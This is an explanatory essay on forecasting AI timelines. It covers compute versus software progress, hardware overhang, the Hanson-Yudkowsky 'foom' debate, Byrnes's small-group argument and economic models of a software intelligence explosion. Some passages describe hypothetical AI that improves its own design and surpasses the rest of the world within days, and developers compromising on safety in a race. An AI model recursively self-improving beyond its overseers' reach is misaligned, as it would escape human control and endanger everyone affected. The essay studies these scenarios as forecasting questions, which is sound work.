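# Hardware or Software, Small Team or Large Project: Two Uncertainties in Forecasting AI Timelines

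## What is being forecast and what the two questions mean

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing any intellectual work that a person can do. Forecasters disagree about the dates, sometimes by decades, and much of the disagreement comes from two questions. The first is whether progress depends mainly on computing power or on better methods. The second is whether a few people or a large organised effort like the Manhattan Project will do the decisive work.

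John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, joked about both questions. Markoff reported in *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite*, a December 2009 New York Times essay, that McCarthy wrote in 1978 that human-level AI "might require" 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. The physicists stand for insight and the Manhattan Project for resources.

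The joke circulates in several versions. Markoff (2011), an obituary of McCarthy, gives it as "1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth the resources of the Manhattan Project", with no Maxwells or Faradays. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* keeps the 1978 figures but makes the last item "the funding of" 0.3 Manhattan Projects. The decimals aren't reliable. The differences in wording are more interesting, because a third of the project's money, workforce or organisation would each be a different thing to ask for.

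### Dates, distributions and abilities

Markoff reports that in a 1963 proposal to the Pentagon's research agency, McCarthy envisioned a thinking machine in about a decade. By 1984, he saw two possibilities. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, quotes him as saying that AI might "fall to brilliance", in which case the field needed only one Einstein and the breakthrough could come any day. McCarthy thought it more likely that AI resembled genetics, where about a century separated Mendel's pea experiments from the discovery of the double helix.

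A forecaster needs a probability distribution, rather than a single date, to express two possibilities like these. The distribution assigns a chance to every possible arrival date and, if the forecaster wishes, to "never". An AI timeline in the strict sense is such a distribution. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and its tails give the chances of very early and very late arrival.

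The median alone can mislead, because a modest change of mind about what kind of problem AI is can move it by three decades. Suppose a forecaster gives McCarthy's "one Einstein" story a 50% chance, with arrival spread evenly over the next 10 years, and the genetics story the other 50%, with arrival at least 40 years away. Every date between year 10 and year 40 is then a median, though the forecaster expects arrival on none of them. If the odds shift to 55:45 in favour of the "one Einstein" story, the median falls to about year 9. If they shift to 45:55, it rises past year 40.

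Forecasters can also share a median but disagree about how likely much earlier or later dates are. Someone who expects AI's arrival to depend on the construction of data centres might have a median of year 10 and put most of the probability between years 8 and 13. Someone who thinks it depends on an idea nobody has had yet might have the same median, but give a 20% chance to the next three years and another 20% to the time after year 50. The difference matters to anyone preparing for early arrival, and it determines how far events that slow or speed up research would move each forecast.

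A timeline is only as clear as its definition of the ability being forecast. The term "thinking machine" did not include a test for what would count as one. A Stanford robot in 1970 followed a white line at under one mile an hour. By 2009 a Stanford team's robot car had driven itself 131 miles, yet Markoff still called it an open question whether any of this amounted to an artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of past forecasts reports that some of the earliest researchers thought human-level machine intelligence "or something like it" might need only a couple of decades of work. The hedge is necessary because the early researchers had not defined what they were forecasting.

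The ranking of recent models changes with the task. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running collection of reports from a research group that measures trends in AI, compared two models in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the group's overall capability index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record in mathematics. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Forecasts for "AI that can replace a research mathematician" and for "AI that can replace a software engineer" may therefore have different medians. A forecast for "human-level AI" has to specify whether it covers both, at what cost per task, and whether physical work counts.

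### Compute, software progress and their product

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train, test or run an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A company uses compute in three ways. Training compute is used to set the internal parameters of a model for release. Experiment compute is used to try out ideas, mostly in smaller runs that compare training recipes. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. The same chips can often do all three jobs, so a company whose chatbot becomes popular may have fewer chips left for research.

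More inference compute can also make a model more capable. Reasoning models use more operations on each question because they write out long intermediate working before they answer. Epoch AI judged them to be as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, at least on some benchmarks.

Software progress is improvement in algorithms, data and training techniques that lets a system reach the same ability with less compute. *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft encyclopedia article (McCarthy, 1978), gives an example from chess. A program considered the seven most plausible moves, seven replies to each, seven answers to each reply and seven replies to those, which makes 7 × 7 × 7 × 7, or 2,401, final positions. Most of this work was unnecessary, because once the program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined,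 it can skip the other replies. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta search. If the program always happens to try the best move first, it needs to evaluate only 97 of the 2,401 positions to choose an equally good move. The efficiency gain is therefore about 25-fold at best, on the same computer.

Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress in one number:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

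Efficiency here is relative to a starting year, when it equals 1. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold. A developer who starts with 100 units of compute has 400 a year later. Each unit now does the work of three under the old methods, so the new training run is equivalent to 1,200 old units, and effective compute has grown 12-fold. After two years it has grown 16 × 9, or 144-fold.

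Because the factors multiply, progress can continue when one of them stalls. Suppose some ability needs 1,000 times the original effective compute. At the invented rates, the developer reaches that level in about 2.8 years, compared with 5 years from compute growth alone and 6.3 years from software progress alone. The last figure assumes that efficiency keeps tripling every year while the stock of chips stays fixed. A large part of the dispute is about this assumption, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use chips.

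The formula has other limitations. It treats efficiency as a single number, although a new method may help a large training run much more than a small one. It also cannot describe gaining an ability that the old methods would never reach at any scale, because no finite multiplier represents that improvement, and it counts only training. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training (the further training that follows a model's initial learning from large amounts of text) and used a smaller model. Anyone using raw training compute to measure ability would have concluded that GPT-5 was less capable than GPT-4.5.

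### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

"Compute is the bottleneck" can mean at least three things, and so can "ideas are the bottleneck". It can mean that this input contributed most to past gains, that adding more of it today would speed progress most, or that it will arrive last of all the things the ability depends on.

A hypothetical laboratory can give a different answer to each of these questions. If its compute grows 4-fold and its efficiency 3-fold, as above, that is two doublings and about 1.6 doublings, so by this accounting compute contributes roughly 56% of the gain in effective compute. This month, however, the laboratory's researchers have thought of 80 experiments worth running, and its chips could run 200. Doubling the chips would achieve nothing this month, while doubling the researchers could double the number of experiments, so at the margin the laboratory is short of people.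 The answer changes again if the ability being forecast is managing a two-year engineering project without help, and a system can learn this only from feedback on complete two-year projects. The last requirement is then the wait for those projects to finish, which neither chips nor researchers will shorten.

Computer chess in the 1970s is a real but less tidy example. In 1967 a program from MIT won a trophy in class D, a low amateur grade. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota open tournament and earned a Master rating. McCarthy thought the improvement was "not as good as it looks", because the Northwestern program ran on an extremely fast computer and examined hundreds of thousands of positions per move. On his account, hardware was responsible for much of the past improvement, but that did not make it what the field needed next. Early in his career, as BBVA OpenMind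 quotes him, McCarthy had said the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of existing machines. He thought the last requirement for human-level intelligence was a general view of the world, which no program had, and that the goal was far off until someone made a breakthrough there.

The answer also depends on the ability being forecast. McCarthy wrote that champion-level chess "without excessive computation" would need new ideas. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it examined around 200 million positions a second. Faster computation accounted for most of chess programs' rise to champion level, but it brought programs little closer to having a general view of the world.

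These distinctions matter because people often confuse the claims. An input may account for most past progress because it became cheap, and there may now be plenty of it. The marginal claim is the useful one for a government deciding whether to restrict chips or a company deciding whom to hire. The arrival date depends on when the last requirement is met. Suppose an ability needs both enough compute and a new idea, each has an even chance of being ready within ten years, and the two are independent. The chance that both are ready by then is only 25%. If either one were enough, the chance would be 75%. Independence is doubtful, since extra compute probably helps researchers find the idea, which would raise the 25%. But a forecaster who works out when there will be enough compute and calls that the arrival date has assumed that the idea will be ready by then.

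### Three meanings of project size

The question of a small team or a large project also needs to be split into parts, because the group that has the key idea, the group that builds the system and the budget behind them can each be small or large.

*The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy's 2006 recollection, describes how he invented alpha-beta search, a shortcut for chess programs, by himself. He did so in response to an unfinished chess program that Alex Bernstein of IBM presented at the 1956 summer workshop, and he recommended it to Bernstein, who was unconvinced. The Northwestern program that reached Master strength two decades later was, by McCarthy's account, the work of two people, Atkins and Slate, but it depended on a very fast computer that others had engineered and paid for. Whether it was a tiny project depends on whether the cost of developing that computer is counted.

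The workshop shows that gathering talented people is not enough to make a joint project. The organisers had planned two months of collective work and hoped for substantial advances. The Rockefeller Foundation gave them half the money they had asked for, but McCarthy attributes the disappointment mainly to the participants, who had their own research agendas, stuck to them, and came and went at different times. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom he calls the stars of the event, stayed only a few days and presented a logic program they had already developed. This is one organiser's memory after fifty years, and McCarthy warns that it covers mainly what interested him, but doubling the grant seems unlikely to have changed anyone's agenda.

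The separate parts are easier to see with the atomic bomb. Ord (2022), a report on the bomb's development, divides the prerequisites into scientific, engineering and political challenges, and gives examples of nations that failed to meet them. A country could know the physics and still lack the factories, or the political will to pay for them. "AI needs a Manhattan Project" might mean that AI needs more scientists, more construction or a government willing to pay, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

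Needing only a few people does not imply a short wait. McCarthy's list adds up to 8.7 physicists, but the originals could not have done their work at the same time, because Maxwell built on Faraday's experiments and Einstein started from Maxwell's equations. Phil Trammell raises a related worry about automated research in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI. Even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

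The answer to one question is often a poor guide to the other, because compute can matter most for a small team and ideas can matter most for a large group. Forty people with $10 billion worth of chips are a small team with a large budget, and a shortage of compute may well be what limits them. Ten thousand academics looking for a missing idea on ordinary computers are a large group with little compute, even if one of them eventually finds it alone.

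A large project gives forecasters more warning than a small team does. Outsiders can see its chip orders, building sites and power contracts, and use them to narrow the range of dates. An idea known to only three people leaves almost no such evidence. If such an idea is all that is missing, the distribution should be wide in both directions, because AI could arrive before anyone sees a build-up, or the build-up could finish before anyone has the idea.

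## Arguments from computing power and from missing ideas

McCarthy thought AI lacked the necessary ideas, while his student Hans Moravec, who became a roboticist, decided it lacked computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls trying to make a computer see in stereo in the early 1970s, when the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do it in real time. A computer that could do the work of a whole nervous system was clearly much further off.

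### The hardware argument

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with robot vision programs. He put the retina's output at a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain should take about 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec expected $1,000 machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

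Moravec's estimates rose from 10^12 in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and then to 10^14. Even a hundredfold error would move the date by less than seven years if computer performance doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s.

Fast hardware alone isn't AI, so the argument needs another step. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford set it out before answering it. The version in Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) runs roughly as follows:

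1. Computers will keep improving exponentially, so processing power greater than the human brain's will be inexpensive within several decades.
2. Once it is inexpensive, someone will probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Moravec had some evidence for the second step, because abilities seemed to appear soon after machines became fast enough for them. Programs could track a white line at a million instructions a second and follow a road at 100 million. Good programs for reading printed text arrived at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached ten million, and versions that could learn unusual typefaces from examples followed once computers passed 100 million. But his list contains only abilities that researchers had managed to program, so it can't show how long the software takes when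 nobody knows the method. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also started from the brain's processing power. He expected superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century, and expected the software to come from methods inspired by the brain.

Shulman and Sandberg cite Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, as another proponent, but he fits the argument less well than Moravec does. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, called a general theory of problem solving the "most critical bottleneck" and thought finding one could take from 1 to 50 years. In his forecast, cheap hardware became decisive only after someone had the theory.

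### Whether the software follows

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularised the term "technological singularity" for the point at which machines surpass human intellect and the future becomes much harder to predict. Even in his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, he expected the software to be tricky and involve many false starts, so human-level machines might arrive only after hardware was well past the brain's computing power.

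In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he went further and considered the possibility that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount of effectiveness, and a billionfold improvement would add nine times that amount. Exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what programs can do.

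The symptoms Vinge listed included large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind the pace of improvement. The second symptom also threatens step 1, because if programs can't make good use of faster chips, customers have less reason to buy them, and hardware progress levels off too. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) called this a "hardware/software equilibrium". He presented it as a scenario but expected a different one. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) still thought hardware was on Moravec's track, and added that if AI failed anyway, the remaining problems would be "revelations in themselves".

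Sandberg's summary of his work with Shulman, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), found that better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. The summary also allowed 30 years for step 2, while the paper allowed 20, and neither figure had much basis.

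Moravec predicted the hardware date well. A high-end gaming graphics card now does roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations a second, and highly capable AI arrived in the same decade, which gives step 2 some support. But cheap machines of that power did not produce that AI. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 required about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a machine doing 10^14 a second would need more than 6,000 years to do that many. Finding and training the software took far more computing power than the argument's focus on $1,000 machines suggests.

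### Hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg replied to the hardware argument by asking what would follow if software were the last requirement. They thought software was likely to come last because research has serial bottlenecks. Some insights are rare, and researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. Sandberg gives the example that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten, although both efforts total 10,000 person-years.

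More hardware can make an AI faster or larger, or run more copies of it, so its effective intelligence grows with the hardware available. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford, with little capacity left for extra copies. Its growth will then depend on how fast hardware improves. If software is last, computers will have kept improving while researchers looked for the missing ideas, so the developers can run many copies immediately.

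Forecasters call this situation a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as having enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. Solomonoff's prices provide an example. He guessed that hardware equivalent to one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the cost would halve about every four years. Suppose a project has $100 million to spend on hardware when the software arrives:

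| Year the software arrives | Hardware cost per copy | Copies on day one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1985 | $10 million | 10 |
| 2005 | about $310,000 | 320 |
| 2025 | about $10,000 | about 10,000 |

A project that succeeded in 1985 would have to wait 40 years before the same money bought 10,000 copies, while one that succeeded in 2025 would have that many at once. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand people were responsible for advancing computer science, so the later project would start with more researchers than the whole field had in 1985. It could also use the spare hardware to run the copies faster. Salamon (2011) points out that if software is holding AI back, there may be enough hardware to run the first systems far faster than human thought.

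Shulman and Sandberg therefore expect AI to arrive more slowly and predictably if it comes early, because it would follow the hardware trend, and sharply if it comes late. Sandberg thought it was hard to make a coherent case for a late, smooth arrival. He worried most about the late case, because most societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough after decades of disappointment, and the leading group would have a reason to compromise on safety.

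The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that running the first AI takes about as much hardware as creating it. Moravec had already suggested that creating it would take much more. He expected factory computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, to do the training, and the factory would then copy the results into many robots. A developer with such a computer could run about 1,000 copies on the day training finished, even if hardware had been the last requirement to be met, so an early arrival could also be abrupt.

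A late arrival could also be smoother than Sandberg thought. In Vinge's equilibrium, hardware stops improving because programs can't use it, so there would be less spare hardware when someone found the missing idea. Or the software might arrive in many pieces, each using the hardware available at the time.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a blog about whether the software would come in a few large pieces or many small ones. The institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise from unimpressive AI to AI far beyond human ability.

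Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could be enough. Humans and chimpanzees have broadly similar brains, yet humans built cities and rockets, so a modest change in design can apparently produce an enormous gain in ability. An AI that understood its own design could improve it, use the improved version to find further improvements, and surpass the rest of the world within weeks or even days. The group that built it might be small. Vinge used the same comparison with early humans in a 2008 essay, and Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* quotes his description of an experiment that finally works and transforms the world in "a matter of hours".

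Hanson thought that ability consists mostly of many specific tools and pieces of knowledge. Innovations are usually small, and they spread because people sell, copy and combine them. A laboratory working alone would be competing with the improvements of an entire economy. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* similarly argues that an AI in a laboratory could spend all its time on self-improvement but would have only the laboratory's resources. If it wanted better hardware and wasn't a hardware expert, it would do better to work at what it was good at and buy the hardware.

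The chimpanzee comparison remains a central point of disagreement. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* argues that brains are already reasonably efficient and that intelligence needs compute in predictable ways, which makes a sudden jump less likely. A commenter objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out humans pulling ahead of other animals. An intermediate view in the discussion is that software alone might bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement over 6 to 12 months before slow, expensive hardware changes became necessary.

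Developments since 2008 favour Hanson on resources. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 language models and found that higher training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Developers' own technical advantages matter more away from the frontier. Yudkowsky did better on generality, since models built on one basic network design now write software, prove theorems and translate, whereas Hanson's picture suggested many separate tools. Their central disagreement, about AI that improves itself with little outside help, is harder to settle from these developments. Neither man had a formal model of such self-improvement in 2008, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) noted that one was still missing, but economists have since built several.

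### Byrnes's small-group argument

Most AI safety researchers now regard the small-group scenario as outdated, because building today's AI took data centres and thousands of engineers. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, still thinks the scenario is right. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that large language models (LLMs) lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that their developers are making up for this lack with enormous amounts of compute and labour.

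Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, though nobody knows how it works. People with the same brain design, unmodified, learned to farm, do science and found companies. Byrnes infers that an AI using a similar algorithm would need something like one gaming graphics card, even for training, and 1,000 times less training compute than developers used for LLMs in 2022.

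Byrnes also thinks little research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, perhaps 0–30 person-years, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs. His estimate covers only the last stretch, after decades of work by many people who haven't found the algorithm. He expects that stretch to take two years at most, and possibly only a single training run. Self-improvement, which was central to Yudkowsky's argument, matters little in Byrnes's, because he thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have passed the critical point. He guesses that this kind of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

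## Economic models of AI research

Byrnes's scenario depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, so data on today's AI companies don't help much in judging it. Economists have modelled a more ordinary possibility, in which AI systems take over the research that people at those companies do now. Better software might then lead to still better software at an accelerating rate, even with the same chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

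### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research at an AI company with one equation:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the company's algorithms, measured as software efficiency. θ is a constant for the general productivity of research and doesn't affect the argument.

The term A^φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a given research effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find; at 0.5, for instance, the same effort brings half the percentage improvement once the algorithms are four times as good. Some gains are available only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance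 between model size and the amount of training data.

F(K, L) is research effort, which combines experiment compute, K, with researchers' labour, L. The exponent λ, the parallel-work penalty, is at most 1 and falls below 1 when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 41%, and doubling the speed of progress takes four times the effort. The penalty also quantifies Sandberg's point about large, short efforts. At the same λ, if research effort is proportional to headcount, 1,000 people working for ten years achieve about three times as much as 10,000 working for one, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

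Whitfill and Wu assume that people did all the research until the end of 2024. They then imagine an AI that can replace a human researcher perfectly and takes c units of compute to run. The company's total research labour becomes:

L = human researchers + (A × inference compute) / c

If A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and all of them can work on raising A again.

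### How easily labour replaces compute

The effect of those extra researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can substitute between labour and compute. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is 2, the company will use about 2% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, it needs the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and won't change the mix however much their relative prices change.

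Whitfill and Wu take the function F from standard economics:

F = [γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight on compute, γ, lies between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose compute (K) stays fixed, labour (L) rises 100-fold and the two have equal weights. If K and L both start at 1, research effort also starts at 1.

- If σ is 0.5, effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), which is about 2.
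- If σ is 1, it rises to the square root of 100, which is 10.
- If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², which is about 30.

Another 100-fold increase in labour would bring effort to 100 if σ is 1 and to about 2,550 if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, effort would rise only from 1.98 to 1.9998. A compute bottleneck keeps it from passing 2 however much labour is added, because the researchers have too few experiments to learn from.

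### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu call growth explosive when the growth rate of A keeps rising without any increase in chips or human researchers. A then reaches infinity in a finite time in the equation, but in reality something the equation omits, such as a physical limit on efficiency, would stop this growth first.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Example: φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7, γ = 0.5 |
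|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so growth explodes |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85, so growth slows |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so growth slows |

When the elasticity is above 1, research can advance with more labour even without more compute. Growth then explodes if the benefit of extra AI researchers, after accounting for diminishing returns from working in parallel, outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

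When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but each increase raises research effort only in proportion to labour's weight in research. With equal weights, labour has to rise 100-fold for research effort to rise 10-fold, so the other terms have to be more favourable.

When the elasticity is below 1, effort reaches a ceiling, and the AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. Growth can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a fixed group of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

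The conditions concern the long run. With an elasticity slightly below 1, this equation rules out an explosion, but research can still become many times faster before reaching the ceiling.

### One dataset, two opposite estimates

Earlier economists had little evidence for choosing a value of σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed that it was 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company picks the cheapest mix of labour and compute, the way its mix changes with relative prices shows how easily one can replace the other.

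They used headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and published estimates of training compute to assemble 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their first specification uses experiment compute directly and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second specification accounts for the growth of models. An experiment that was informative for a small model in 2016 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest training runs. They therefore replace experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculate by dividing experiment compute by training compute. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically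 indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

The same data can support both answers, as a hypothetical company illustrates. Over several years, its wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth of its starting level, and its headcount quadruples, while its training compute and experiment compute each rise 1,000-fold.

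Compute per researcher has risen 250-fold in response to a 10-fold fall in the relative price of compute, which implies an elasticity of about 2.4. But each near-frontier experiment now uses 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much as before. The company runs the same number of these experiments with four times as many researchers, so experiments per researcher have fallen only 4-fold in response to a 100-fold rise in their price. This implies an elasticity of about 0.3.

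The choice between the estimates therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Whitfill and Wu note that the first specification has better data, but that if it described research correctly, adding training compute shouldn't have changed its estimate.

Neither estimate is precise. When the sample is limited to the 16 observations from 2020 onwards, the first estimate falls to 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the full-sample estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but a value below 1 implies the ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), which Whitfill and Wu both co-authored, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

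### The assumption of a fixed third

The data on experiment compute is the weakest, because companies rarely disclose it. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

Epoch AI used reports of the same spending but reached a different ratio. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the research spending incurred in 2024 at about $2 billion, two-thirds of the training figure. It also couldn't tell how OpenAI separated research from training, so it combined them as $5 billion of research and development.

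Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work. Whitfill and Wu measured training compute from published models, so a comparable ratio of other research to final training would be about nine to one. They used one to three, which is lower by a factor of nearly 30.

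This error affects the estimated elasticity only if the ratio changed over time. If the true ratio had been nine to one in every year, the figures for experiment compute would be too low by the same factor throughout, and the estimate would be unchanged. Whitfill and Wu also adjust for constant differences between companies. But if the ratio had changed so that the invented company's experiment compute grew 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, its two elasticities would be 1.4 and 0.8, and the contradiction would nearly disappear.

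Nobody has published data on how the ratio changes over time. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 22.6% of research and development spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, so the ratio evidently varies between companies. But each figure covers only about a year. The figures are also in dollars rather than operations, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle while researchers fix failed jobs.

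The assumption that experiment compute is always a third of training compute is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the fit is nearly perfect. The estimate of −0.10 is therefore poor evidence that compute and labour are perfect complements.

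Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute and measure the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

Without good data on AI research, sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI's version of the sceptical argument uses an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Tom Davidson responds in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The table below applies the formula for F to 0.7 and to higher elasticities, with compute fixed and equal weights.

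| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Maximum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.71 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 8 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | none |

If AI research resembled manufacturing, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30, because abundant researchers could shrink experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. Manufacturing, such as making washing machines, has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Davidson bases this argument on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could defend a low maximum.

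Davidson has other reasons to distrust the borrowed elasticity figures. They usually rest on data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days. The figures also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey Davidson cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best.

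Davidson also points out that there may be several routes to better AI, such as better data or better tools around existing models. The formula assumes that all research needs compute, but if even one route requires few large experiments, a company with abundant labour can concentrate on that route.

The most important reply, in terms of the equation, is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. When both inputs to F double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity is. This removes the ceiling, and the condition for explosive growth is again φ + λ > 1.

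Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that efficiency gains don't increase their number because researchers use the gains to make the frontier more capable. Davidson replies that, if this were right, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, but software progress didn't slow.

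That is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence about how research would progress with fixed compute, because the number of researchers and the total compute available for experiments both grew throughout those ten years. Some innovations also save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so progress might have continued partly because the runs were growing.

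Davidson chooses an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He argues that the exact value makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows a threefold gap when labour has grown only 1,000-fold, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning for the first year. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

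### Returns to research

If the shortage of compute doesn't stop the process, the outcome depends on the returns to research, which are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation, these returns are λ/(1 − φ), or 1.4 when λ is 0.7 and φ is 0.5. Progress accelerates if returns are above 1, because each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than enough to supply the next doubling. If returns are below 1, the gain in efficiency is too small to supply the next doubling.

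Economists estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of software in a 2025 report, and Tadepalli gives their range as 1 to 4. Tadepalli's comparison also includes central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

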